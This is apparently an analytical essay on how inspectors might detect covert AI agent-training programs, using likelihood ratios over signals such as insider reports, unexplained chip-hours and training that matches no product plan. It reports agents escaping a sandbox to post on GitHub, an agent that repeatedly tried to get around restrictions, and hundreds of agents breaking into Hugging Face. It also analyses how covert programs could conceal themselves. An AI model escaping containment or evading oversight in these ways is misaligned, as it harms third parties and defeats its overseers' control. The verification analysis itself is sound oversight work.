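People inside a program can reveal its purpose, which outside signals can't. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* calls human intelligence, such as a leak from someone who knows, "the surest way" to locate a hidden nuclear store. A building the size of a house can hold hundreds of weapons and needs few staff, so satellites would probably miss it. The report cites Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who spoke publicly about Israel's undeclared nuclear work; high-level defectors from Iraq and North Korea; and the people who passed Manhattan Project secrets to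 the Soviet Union.

This judgement is about which method is most likely to find something, not whether most reports are true. An Iraqi informant code-named Curveball described working as a chemical engineer for his country's biological weapons programme. Karvetski and Mandel cite his claims as part of the significant evidence that motivated the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He said he had first-hand knowledge but had fabricated the claims, so a claim of direct access is not enough to make a report reliable.

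Analysts can also reject a true report. The British committee's findings reached Moscow through a Soviet agent in October 1941, but no one acted on them. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap because information from the same spies seemed too good. About a year later, officials showed the report to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who judged that very good physicists had clearly written it. Beria couldn't assess the contents himself, but someone in Moscow could have assessed them much earlier.

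Intelligence services often grade a source and its information separately. In the system Karvetski and Mandel describe, A means a completely reliable source and F one whose reliability nobody can judge, while 1 means completely credible information and 3 means possibly true. These grades aren't likelihood ratios. Suppose a source gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not a company has a covert program. An accusation from that source has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which raises a 1% probability of a covert program to only about 8%.

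### How false reports limit the ratio

Insider reports have a higher false-alarm rate at larger companies because more employees could make a false accusation. Suppose that one employee in 50,000 falsely accuses a compliant company each year, through a grudge or a misunderstanding. A company with 100 staff then has a 0.2% chance of at least one false report in a year, and one with 5,000 staff has a 9.5% chance. If 30% of covert programs also produce a true report, the likelihood ratio is about 150 at the small company and 4 at the large one. An anonymous accusation should therefore move an analyst much less when it concerns a large developer than when it concerns a small one.

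The chance that an insider reports a covert program depends on how many people know its purpose. If each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 39% with 50 such people and 10% with ten. A program hidden inside a company could keep the number low, because most engineers would see only training runs that resemble product work. In the Soviet atomic bomb project, Kurchatov did not tell most of his scientists about the intelligence he had received, and many of them believed that another Soviet group had solved the same problems.

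To encourage people to come forward, the National Academies discuss laws that would require individuals to report violations to an international commission and grant them immunity. Such laws would probably increase false reports too. In the Soviet Union, where people routinely denounced one another, a secret police official told Khariton that he had received many letters about him and believed none of them.

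Suppose such a law raises the hit rate from 30% to 50% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%. The ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate falls from 30 to 17. Among 1,000 organisations with ten covert programs, inspectors would hear about five programs instead of three, but would receive about 30 false reports instead of 10. Finding two more programs is probably worth investigating 20 more false reports, even though each report is weaker evidence.

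### What makes a report stronger

Analysts can first use payroll records, building passes and computer logs to check whether the person making a report worked on the project they describe. If the records confirm this for 80% of true reports but only half of false ones, counting only the confirmed reports would raise a ratio of 30 true reports per false one to 48. The improvement is modest because a resentful employee of an innocent company can make a false report and still appear in these records.

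A checkable detail is stronger evidence if it would be unlikely without a covert program. A correct floor plan shows only that the informant has been in the building. The location of a log in which staff recorded forbidden training under a false project name would be much stronger, because inspectors could go and read it. In South Africa, which announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, inspectors both interviewed former managers and workers and recalculated the enrichment plant's output from its daily records. The result matched the declared stock of uranium to within about 5%.

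A second source can add as much as the first, but only if it is independent. In the first section, an insider report with a ratio of 30 raised the probability of a covert program from 1% to 23%. A second, independent report would raise it to 90%. But two colleagues may repeat the same rumour or share a grudge. If a tenth of false reports lead to a second false one in this way, the second report has a ratio of only 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and the probability rises to only 48%. Investigators should therefore ask each person how they learned what they know and who they have discussed it with.

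### Estimated ranges

The rates in this table are illustrative judgements, informed where possible by the counts above. They compare covert programs with permitted developers that train their own agents.

| Signal | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertises agent or reinforcement-learning jobs | 40–90% | 70–95% | 0.4–1.3 |
| Hires agent trainers but no sales or support staff for 18 months | 20–60% | 20–40% | 0.5–3 |
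| Gathers researchers at one site | 60–95% | 60–95% | 0.6–1.6 |
| Employs several known researchers who have dropped out of view | 10–40% | 5–20% | 0.5–8 |
| Has never published much and stays silent | 80–98% | 60–95% | 0.8–1.6 |
| Used to publish on agents and stops on that subject alone | 15–50% | 5–20% | 0.8–10 |
| Insider report, unchecked | 10–40% | 1–10% | 1–40 |
| Insider report, with access and incriminating detail confirmed | 5–25% | 0.2–1% | 5–125 |

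The last row has the highest ratio, but the upper end of its range depends on a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. To support that rate by counting, we would need about 1,500 compliant companies with no false reports of this quality, so a ratio near 100 would need a causal argument to support it.

Most covert programs would never produce a confirmed report, so inspectors shouldn't just wait for one. The National Academies suggest confidential interviews with the people most likely to know. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, 50 of whom know about a covert program, and each of those 50 has a 10% chance of admitting it in an interview. Interviewing 20 randomly chosen staff would have a 2% chance of producing an admission. If compute accounting had found unexplained chip-hours, and 40 of the 200 people who used those chips knew what the chip-hours were for, interviewing 20 of those 200 would have about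 a 33% chance.

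## Product and release signals

A company's public record can help investigators choose which project to ask about in interviews. Outsiders can compare its chips with its sales, and its products with the models its staff use. They can also ask who owns an agent found on someone else's computers. Permitted developers also leave a lot of work unexplained, so most of these comparisons are weak evidence until an auditor can see what that work is for.

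### Computing capacity that customers don't use

An analyst can roughly estimate from a company's revenue how much of its computing serves customers:

share explained by sales = (revenue × fraction spent on serving customers) / (price per chip-hour × chip-hours available)

For example, a company with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If it earns $1 billion a year and spends 40% of that on serving customers, at $2 per chip-hour, that work uses 200 million chip-hours, or 23% of the total. The other 77% is several hundred times what Xiaomi needed for the reinforcement-learning run described earlier.

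A gap of that size is probably normal, because developing models takes so much computing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips. Their sample disclosure gives 64% to research that makes models more capable and 19% to serving customers. These figures are invented, though they presumably chose a split they found plausible. Measured figures are harder to find. Anthropic has said that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research in one week of July 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, but that doesn't show how much computing went to serving customers.

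The estimate from revenue is also rough. If the company spends 20% of its revenue on serving customers, sales account for 11% of its chip-hours, and if it spends 60%, they account for 34%. Free users add to the error because they use chips without bringing in revenue. An unexplained share of 80% or even 90% is therefore weak evidence. At 95%, this company would be paying about $1.75 billion a year for chips and using less than $90 million worth of them to serve customers. That could be normal before the company releases its first product, but it would be strange 18 months after the release.

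Even a precise estimate would miss most programs hidden inside a company. If managers take 5% of the company's chips from permitted research, customers still use the same share and the gap doesn't change. If they take the chips from customers, the gap widens by only five points and the company loses sales. Those sales may be easy to make at the moment, since demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to a May 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

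A stand-alone covert program has no customers, so sales don't explain its chips. But sales also don't explain the chips of a classified project or a start-up that hasn't launched. Looking for chips that the best-known AI companies don't use wouldn't narrow the search much. Most of the world's AI chips would match, judging by the headline of another newsletter that Epoch AI lists, "Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)".

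The normal gap also depends on the rules. Dean and Larsen's second example is a company that has agreed to slow its research and devotes 20% of its computing to more capable models and 51% to customers. If every company had to keep to that split, a gap of 80% would need an explanation.

### Models that developers keep for themselves

Signs that a company has something better than its products do little to distinguish a covert program from ordinary product work. A covert program has an agent that it doesn't sell, but in 2026 the best-known developers openly had models better than their products.

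OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. A limited group of staff used the model under monitoring. The model repeatedly tried to get around restrictions that had stopped earlier models, so OpenAI suspended access, added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions, and then let a limited group use it again. The public had no access to the model throughout this period.

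In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out figures that the company wants to publish regularly. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Claude, the company's model, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic said that Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

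Some of Anthropic's agents run on models it hasn't released. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. It found three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI also included a stronger unreleased model when it published a measure of its progress in November.

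Both companies in the sample show the signal, but two is a tiny sample, and they were included because they disclosed the practice. On that count alone, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would start at 16%, which allows a likelihood ratio of up to 6.3. But the rate is probably high, because a developer has to finish training a model before releasing it, and staff will usually test it in the meantime. Nearly every company that trains and keeps improving its own models will therefore have a better one than it sells for part of the year. If 80–98% of permitted developers show the signal, the ratio can't exceed 1.25.

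How long a company holds a model back is limited evidence of a covert program. One of Anthropic's three models finished training in July and was still unreleased in November, and METR found an unreleased model dating from 2022. A developer may hold a model back because it is unsafe, costs too much to run, or will be replaced by a better one.

The number of agents is no better as a signal. A covert program might run only 300, which would be 1% of the number on Anthropic's platform. Blocked actions are also too common to treat each one as evidence of forbidden autonomy. Anthropic's monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked one in 47,000. That is more than 20,000 blocked actions, or about one every two minutes.

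OpenAI's model was general-purpose and could work unattended for days, so it may well have crossed the working threshold for a general agent. If a tools-only rule made permitted developers give up such models, having one would again be a useful signal, as would broad agent training.

Under a tools-only rule, a better signal would be a general agent that a company leaves off the list of internal systems it gives inspectors. The list would have to cover each version with different tools or permissions. Some honest companies would still omit one, for instance because a team considered it a test version of the product. If 1–5% of permitted developers did so, and inspectors found a missing agent at 30–70% of covert programs, the signal would be 6 to 70 times as common among covert programs as among permitted developers.

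### Agents on other people's systems

Outsiders sometimes come across an unreleased agent by accident. OpenAI tested its long-running model internally on a task based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions and submitted them on GitHub, even though its sandbox was supposed to block outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. OpenAI notes that six successive record entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest.

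The submission gave strangers a better training method, but they couldn't tell from it whether the company behind it had broken a rule, and a talented person could have come up with the same method.

A more serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability. METR's separate investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI paused some of its training after the discovery, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

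An incident like this can expose an agent that nobody outside the developer knew about, without an informant or an inspection. Even careful managers can't reliably prevent such incidents, because they may not know what their agents are doing. OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agent. Longer-running agents may leave more traces, since they have more time to escape containment.

But a declared developer caused both incidents while testing its models, so neither was evidence of a covert program. If 5–30% of covert programs and 5–30% of permitted developers cause a known incident in a given year, a covert program is between about 0.2 and 6 times as likely to cause one as a permitted developer. We don't have enough cases to narrow that range much.

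Most traces that agents leave are ordinary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, makes about 2.6 million public contributions a week on GitHub, 4.5% of the total, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025. If a covert program's agents made ten public contributions a week, Claude Code would make 260,000 for each one. An analyst therefore has to look for something that released agents can't do or wouldn't normally do, such as breaking into a company.

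An incident is more informative if nobody admits to it. Suppose that 80% of serious intrusions by unidentified agents come from declared developers, 15% from criminals using publicly available agents, and 5% from covert programs. Inspectors ask every declared developer to search its records, and a developer that was responsible admits it 90% of the time. If nobody admits responsibility, the probabilities change as follows (all figures are illustrative).

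| Source of the intrusion | Before the search | After no developer owns up |
|---|---|---|
| Declared developer | 80% | 29% |
| Criminals with available agents | 15% | 54% |
| Covert program | 5% | 18% |

The developers' silence multiplies the odds of a covert program by about four, but criminals become the most likely explanation. This evidence also indicates only that a covert program may exist somewhere. To connect the program to an organisation, investigators would need evidence such as payment records for the servers the agents used.

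They would also have to decide how long to wait. OpenAI took a week to find the cause and then told the public. A covert program would say nothing, so that week is not a guide to how long attributing an incident to one would take. It does suggest that three days of silence from declared developers is very weak evidence that none of them is responsible.

If investigators discover that a company found its agents responsible for an incident and hid the finding, the concealment is better evidence than the incident itself. But a company might hide such a finding only to avoid lawsuits or embarrassment, so I would not go far beyond a ratio of 1 to 30.

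### A real product as cover

If a company has a product that people pay for, that should reassure an analyst more about some kinds of covert program than about others.

A program hidden inside a product company has that company's product and customers. If 90% of permitted developers also have paying customers, the likelihood ratio for customers is 1 / 0.9, or 1.1, so finding customers doesn't count against this kind of program. A stand-alone program doesn't need customers. If 10% of such programs sell something as a front, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11, so finding real customers cuts the odds of a stand-alone program to a ninth of what they were.

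In the earlier illustration, six of ten covert programs were stand-alone and four were hidden inside companies. The combined hit rate is then

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46

and the ratio is 0.46 / 0.9, or about 0.5. The product halves the odds that the organisation runs a covert program. It also changes what an analyst should look for, because if there is a program, the probability that it is hidden inside the company rises from 40% to 87%. There would be little point in searching for an undeclared data centre, and more in asking what the declared chips are doing.

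A stand-alone program could set up a front cheaply by downloading an open-weight model and selling it as a coding assistant. The analyst should therefore check how much computing the product could plausibly need. Sales of $1 million a year would pay for 500,000 chip-hours at $2 each, enough to run 57 chips all year. If the organisation has 10,000 chips, the product would account for almost none of them. If the organisation claims to have many free users, it should be able to show their traffic.

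An established company's product is much better cover. It gives the company an ordinary reason to buy environments, rent sandboxes and hire reinforcement-learning engineers. It can also supply training data. Dean and Larsen treat customer use that feeds back into training as a separate item in their accounts, so a covert program could learn from customers' work without buying recordings.

### What auditors can see

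Outsiders can misjudge even a declared developer's progress if they look only at its products. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress hasn't changed apart from one jump. When internal models are included, METR estimates that benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also compared private data with the risk report that Anthropic published in August, and said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

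METR saw scores for unreleased models, training compute in different fields, spending on agents over time and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 staff. Its view of what might slow the company's progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. An analyst with only the public record should expect to be wrong about such things fairly often.

Even in this assessment, some topics were off limits in interviews, and Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check,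 but says that publishing the details could help others go faster. Since a permitted developer withheld material even from outsiders it had invited in, a refusal to share something is weak evidence of a covert program. Inspectors under a tools-only rule would still need the right to see such material and show it to the regulator.

With that right, they could ask what each training task is for. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose letting inspectors inside AI companies read messages, code and job records. They argue that inspectors could see directly whether training data targets coding, computer use or medical diagnosis, and that an unapproved training run would be as hard to hide as a plane leaving a runway. That is plausible for an undeclared run, but less so for one that a covert program declared as product work.

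To catch a false declaration, inspectors can compare the training tasks with the company's product plan. The company files the plan before training starts, so that managers can't write one later to fit the training. The plan lists each product, its users, the software it will operate and the decisions people will still make. Inspectors then pick training jobs at random, examine the tasks and scoring methods, and ask which planned product needs them. If the plan requires the product to get approval before each payment, but the training rewards an agent for paying suppliers without asking, the tasks don't match the plan.

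The records for such a check could come from the system Dean and Larsen describe, which links every research job to a named owner, its code and datasets, and any agent that started it. They also suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random and weighted by the computing they use, but only from work that doesn't make models more capable. An inspector looking for agents would also have to sample capability research, because it includes agent training.

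If a program uses a share s of the computing and inspectors draw n jobs in this way, the probability of drawing at least one of its jobs is

1 − (1 − s)^n

Fifty runs the size of Xiaomi's would use about 7% of a year's computing at a company with 100,000 chips. With 30 draws, inspectors would have an 89% chance of picking at least one of these runs. If they recognised only half of the runs they picked, they would have a 66% chance of identifying at least one. A single run would use 0.15% of the year's computing, and inspectors would have a 4% chance of picking it.

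Checking totals alone would work less well. Dean and Larsen think that extra checks could keep the error in audited accounts to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. A program of 50 runs would therefore barely exceed the error. Such a program would also be counted as research on more capable models, along with the company's permitted work. Inspectors can sample only what they know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, makes this point by giving auditors two separate jobs, which are to check that the visible computing follows the declared split and to check that there is no hidden computing.

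Comparing training tasks with product plans should give fewer false alarms than judging a company's purchases from outside, because inspectors can see products that the company hasn't announced. Some mismatches will remain at permitted developers, because researchers try ideas that no product needs yet and training in one field can improve a model in another. If a large part of the training matches no plan at 40–75% of covert programs and 2–10% of permitted developers, this mismatch is 4 to 38 times as common at covert programs.

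The comparison works best for narrow products. A company that plans "an assistant for all office work" can justify nearly any task, so inspectors would have to rely on how much the training rewards acting without approval. It may also be hard to agree on what counts as narrow. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, give narrow product development its own category, but suggest dropping it if people can't apply it consistently. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss actual capability research. That makes sense for a limit on computing, where a mistake means some lost research, but an inspector who used the same classification to accuse companies would accuse too many.

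The next table compares covert programs with permitted developers that train their own agents. The rates are illustrative judgements. They apply to organisations under a tools-only rule, except in the rows on stronger models and internal agents, which assume current practice continues.

| Signal | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales explain less than a quarter of chip-hours | 50–90% | 40–80% | 0.6–2.3 |
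| Customers use less than 5% of chip-hours 18 months after a launch | 10–40% | 2–15% | 0.7–20 |
| Has a stronger model than it sells | 80–98% | 80–98% | 0.8–1.2 |
| Runs thousands of agents internally | 50–90% | 50–90% | 0.6–1.8 |
| Leaves a general agent off its list for inspectors | 30–70% | 1–5% | 6–70 |
| Its agents cause a known incident on an outside system | 5–30% | 5–30% | 0.2–6 |
| Hides such an incident after finding the cause | 3–15% | 0.5–3% | 1–30 |
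| Has paying customers (stand-alone program) | 5–20% | 85–95% | 0.05–0.24 |
| Has paying customers (program hidden inside a company) | 98–100% | 85–95% | 1.0–1.2 |
| Much of its training matches no product plan | 40–75% | 2–10% | 4–38 |

The unlisted agent and the unmatched training could easily come from the same project, so an analyst who finds both shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios. With prior odds of 1 to 99, unmatched training alone would raise the probability of a covert program to between 4% and 28%. Inspectors could then ask the people who chose the training tasks what the tasks were for.

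## Ranking the signals and working through a case

Inspectors can't check every training job at every company, so they need to know which signals to look for first. The table ranks 16 signals from the last four sections by likelihood ratio, which is the middle of the hit-rate range divided by the middle of the false-alarm range. The full range of the ratio is in brackets. The second column is a judgement of how bad the signal would sound in a briefing. Imitation means that organisations without a covert program come to show the signal, intentionally or not.

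Nearly all the rates are illustrative, and the last column lists the basis for each. The comparison group is permitted developers that train their own agents, except in the shell company row, where a tenth of the group are smugglers.

| Signal | Looks suspicious | Hit rate | Likelihood ratio | Concealment and imitation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider report, access and detail confirmed | Very | 5–25% | 25 (5–125) | Telling few staff prevents it; hard to fake | Judgement, cases from other fields |
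| General agent missing from the list for inspectors | Slightly | 30–70% | 17 (6–70) | Hard to hide from inspectors with full access; honest omissions imitate it | Judgement |
| Much of the training matches no product plan | Slightly | 40–75% | 9.6 (4–38) | A very broad plan hides it | Judgement |
| Undeclared data centre above 10 megawatts | Very | 5–30% | 5.8 (1–30) | Smaller sites avoid it; hard to fake | Judgement, small satellite test |
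| Unexplained chip-hours after follow-up (program inside a company) | Slightly | 30–70% | 5.6 (2–23) | False declarations hide it; poor records imitate it | Judgement, arithmetic |
| Shell company buys the chips | Very | 30–70% | 5.2 (2–12) | Renting avoids it; smugglers imitate it | Judgement, smuggling estimates |
| Insider report, unchecked | Very | 10–40% | 4.5 (1–40) | Easy to fake | Judgement, historical cases |
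| Bought tasks still fit no product after 18 months | Somewhat | 20–60% | 4.4 (1.3–20) | Making the tasks in-house hides it | Judgement, market prices |
| Several known researchers have dropped out of view | Very | 10–40% | 2.0 (0.5–8) | Easy to avoid; start-ups imitate it | Judgement |
| Rollouts with over a day of active work | Very | 10–40% | 1.1 (0.2–20) | Invisible from outside; may become common | Five published accounts |
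| Chip readings that indicate training | Somewhat | 99% | 1.0 | Costly to hide | Measured on a classifier |
| Its agents cause an incident on an outside system | Very | 5–30% | 1.0 (0.2–6) | Hard to prevent | A few public cases |
| Has a stronger model than it sells | Very | 80–98% | 1.0 (0.8–1.2) | Easy to hide from outsiders | Two companies, reasoning |
| Buys AI chips in large numbers | Somewhat | 40–90% | 0.9 (0.4–1.8) | Renting avoids it | Judgement |
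| Buys training environments from outside sellers | Somewhat | 30–90% | 0.9 (0.3–1.8) | Easy to avoid | A seller's claim about five labs |
| Advertises agent or reinforcement-learning jobs | Somewhat | 40–90% | 0.8 (0.4–1.3) | Easy to avoid | Count of six Chinese developers |

The ranges overlap so much that the exact order means little. An analyst shouldn't give an undeclared data centre more weight than unexplained chip-hours just because its ratio is 5.8 rather than 5.6. But the top eight signals are probably informative, and the bottom seven are close to useless until someone measures them better.

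### Where suspicion and evidence disagree

Incidents in which agents break into another company's computers have a ratio of about 1, because declared developers cause them too. They are therefore very weak evidence that a developer also runs an undeclared program, even though they look worse than almost anything else in the table. The danger still justifies alarm, and the developer should have to fix the problem.

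Day-long rollouts and a secret, stronger model are also much weaker signals than they sound. Both reflect what an AI system can do, and permitted developers want capable systems just as much.

Unexplained chip-hours, a missing entry in a list, and training tasks that fit no product plan are more informative than they seem. Each comes from comparing two records that should agree, and the people running a covert program have to either leave a mismatch somewhere or lie to hide it. A busy analyst might still pass these signals to a junior colleague because they look like bookkeeping problems.

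A shell company looks suspicious and is also fairly good evidence, even with smugglers in the comparison group.

### Why the ratio alone misleads

A signal with a very high ratio may rarely appear. To compare it with a more common signal, an analyst can calculate how much evidence each would provide on average if a covert program existed.

The first section measured the weight of a signal by the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A deciban is a tenth of that unit:

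weight in decibans = 10 × log10(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 10 is worth 10 decibans, a ratio of 2 is worth about 3, and a ratio of 1 is worth 0. Alan Turing named the unit, according to Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*. Turing's codebreakers recorded weights of evidence on sheets printed in the town of Banbury, so he called ten decibans a ban. Good, who was Turing's statistical assistant, thinks that a deciban (a ratio of about 5 to 4) or half a deciban is about the smallest change that people can perceive directly. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Anyone who doesn’t agree must be a Marxist!* points out that Turing's only evidence for this limit was the codebreakers' experience.

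Turing also calculated the expected weight of evidence to judge a codebreaking procedure before using it. For a signal of a covert program, the calculation is

expected weight = hit rate × weight if present + (1 − hit rate) × weight if absent

Suppose 2% of covert programs and 0.02% of compliant organisations show a signal. Its ratio is 100, so seeing it adds 20 decibans. But 98% of covert programs don't show it, and its absence subtracts 0.09 decibans. The expected weight is

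0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × (−0.09) ≈ 0.3 decibans

Another signal appears in 60% of covert programs and 12% of compliant organisations. Its ratio is only 5, so its presence adds 7.0 decibans and its absence subtracts 3.4. The expected weight is

0.60 × 7.0 + 0.40 × (−3.4) ≈ 2.8 decibans

On average, checking for the second signal gives about nine times as much evidence, although its ratio is one-twentieth as large.

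The same calculation changes the order of the signals in the ranked table. These figures use the midpoint of each range of rates, so they are illustrative too.

| Signal | Weight if present | Weight if absent | Expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent missing from the list | +12.2 | −2.9 | 4.7 |
| Training matches no product plan | +9.8 | −3.4 | 4.2 |
| Unexplained chip-hours after follow-up | +7.4 | −2.6 | 2.4 |
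| Shell company buys the chips | +7.1 | −2.6 | 2.3 |
| Insider report, confirmed | +14.0 | −0.7 | 1.5 |
| Bought tasks still fit no product | +6.5 | −1.8 | 1.5 |
| Insider report, unchecked | +6.6 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| Undeclared data centre | +7.7 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| Advertises agent jobs | −1.0 | +3.0 | 0.4 |
| Has a stronger model than it sells | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The confirmed insider report falls from first place to fifth because most covert programs never produce one. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, partly because these methods can test many different claims. They can work very well when an insider talks, but that happens rarely, so the report's expected weight is still low.

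An undeclared data centre falls from fourth to eighth in the ranking. Analysts can search for one by satellite without the operator's help, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as one verification method among several. But Scher and Thiergart expect chip tracking to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers may be able to train one model across many smaller sites.

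Expected weight is only an average. Turing found that if the combined weight from several checks follows a bell curve, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of the expected weight. For checks that provide 10 decibans on average, the standard deviation would be about 9.5, and roughly one covert program in seven would look more innocent after the checks than before. Good calls the variance of Turing's own procedure "disconcertingly large".

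### Screening and confirmation

Common signals with moderate ratios are better for screening every company, while rare signals with high ratios are better for confirming a suspicion inspectors already have about one.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organisations, 5 run covert programs. The signal found in 60% of covert programs and 12% of compliant organisations would flag 3 of the programs and about 119 compliant organisations. That is far too many organisations to accuse, but it reduces the files to examine from 1,000 to about 122. The signal with rates of 2% and 0.02% would usually flag nobody. Over ten such groups, it would flag on average one covert program and two compliant organisations.

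Chip-hour accounts and comparisons with product plans are therefore good screening checks. Inspectors can repeat them on a schedule at every declared company, and a clean result is some evidence against a covert program. The list of internal agents could work for both screening and confirmation if inspectors have enough access to find agents a company left off.

A confirmed insider report is mainly useful for confirming suspicions. Inspectors can't control whether they receive one, but they can cheaply keep a reporting channel open and then interview people at the companies that screening has flagged.

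The threshold for raising an alarm also matters. Rahman and Tajdari point out that their classifier gives a probability of training, so its user can choose how high that probability must be. A regulator might accept more false alarms to catch every training run, while a cloud provider might set a higher threshold to avoid troubling its customers. Similarly, inspectors could take a first look at any company with at least 12% of its chip-hours unexplained, but treat the gap as serious evidence only if it reaches 20%.

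The ranking should also account for how long each check takes and how much confidential information it exposes. A check that yields 1 deciban of evidence in an hour may be a better first step than one that yields 4 decibans but takes a month and exposes a company's trade secrets.

### How concealment and imitation weaken a signal

Concealment lowers the hit rate, and imitation raises the false-alarm rate. If a share c of the covert programs that would have shown a signal hide it, and an extra share m of all compliant organisations start to show it, the ratio becomes

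hit rate × (1 − c) / (false-alarm rate + m)

For the signal with rates of 60% and 12%, the ratio falls from 5 to 2.5 if half the covert programs that would have shown it hide it, or if twice as many compliant organisations show it. The expected weight falls from 2.8 decibans to 0.5 in the first case and to 1.3 in the second. Concealment lowers the weight more because inspectors see the signal less often and can also draw less reassurance from its absence.

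Rare signals are far more vulnerable to imitation. Suppose each of the two signals starts to appear in an extra 1 in 500 compliant organisations. The ratio of 5 barely changes, but the ratio of 100 falls to 9. This is a particular problem for insider reports, because a competitor or a prankster could send false ones. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will matter more because AI will flood the information environment with disinformation and noise. If so, inspectors will have to spend more time confirming who those sources are.

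Signals should stay more useful when they come from activities that a covert program can't avoid or easily disguise. The program can easily reword a job advertisement or stop publishing, but training an agent still requires using computing capacity, giving the model something to practise on and telling at least a few people what the work is for.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding training from a facility's power meter, mostly in simulation. Only one hid much of it, and in a small real training run that method needed 93–267% more computation to reach the same result. Even with that method, at least 87% of the simulated runs were detected from the meter readings within a day. These results matter only where an operator has declared that it isn't training, but they show how avoiding one signal can strengthen another. In the earlier example of chip-hour accounts, where the standard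 deviation among honest companies was 4 percentage points, a program that diverted 5% of a company's chip-hours had a ratio of 4.7. If disguising the program doubled the diverted share to 10%, the ratio would rise to 8.5.

A program that declares its training as product work leaves no unexplained chip-hours, but that training may not match the developer's product plans. Suppose half of covert programs leave chip-hours unexplained, and 60% of the rest have training that fits no plan. Inspectors who use both checks would see at least one signal at 80% of covert programs. If 9% of permitted developers fail the chip-hour check and 6% independently fail the comparison with product plans, about 14% would fail at least one. Inspectors would still be only 5.5 times as likely to see a signal at a covert program as at a permitted developer, but the expected weight is 4.7 decibans, about twice that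 of the chip-hour accounts alone.

As in the blind exercise with mock programs, analysts should measure hit rates against people who are trying to hide. Rahman and Tajdari did this over five rounds, alternately improving the disguises and the classifier. They then tested the classifier on each of 20 families of disguise after leaving that family out of its training, and detection fell below 90% for five families.

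### A worked case

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant and has declared its data centres, and that 1 in 200 comparable companies hides a covert program. The prior odds are then 1 to 199, or −23 decibans, so it would take 23 decibans of evidence to reach even odds.

An analyst begins with three facts. The company has a much stronger model than it sells (a ratio of 1.05), its sales explain less than a quarter of its chip-hours (1.2), and its rollouts run for more than a day of active work (1.1). A memo that listed them would make uncomfortable reading. Together they give

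1/199 × 1.05 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.39/199

or a probability of 0.7%. All three add up to 1.4 decibans, close to the smallest change that Good thinks people notice.

Suppose the analyst leaves those facts aside and looks at the chip-hour accounts. After several months of follow-up, a large block of time on the same chips still belongs to no declared project. If 60% of covert programs inside companies and 3% of permitted developers would leave such a gap, the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds become 20 to 199, and the probability of a covert program is 9%.

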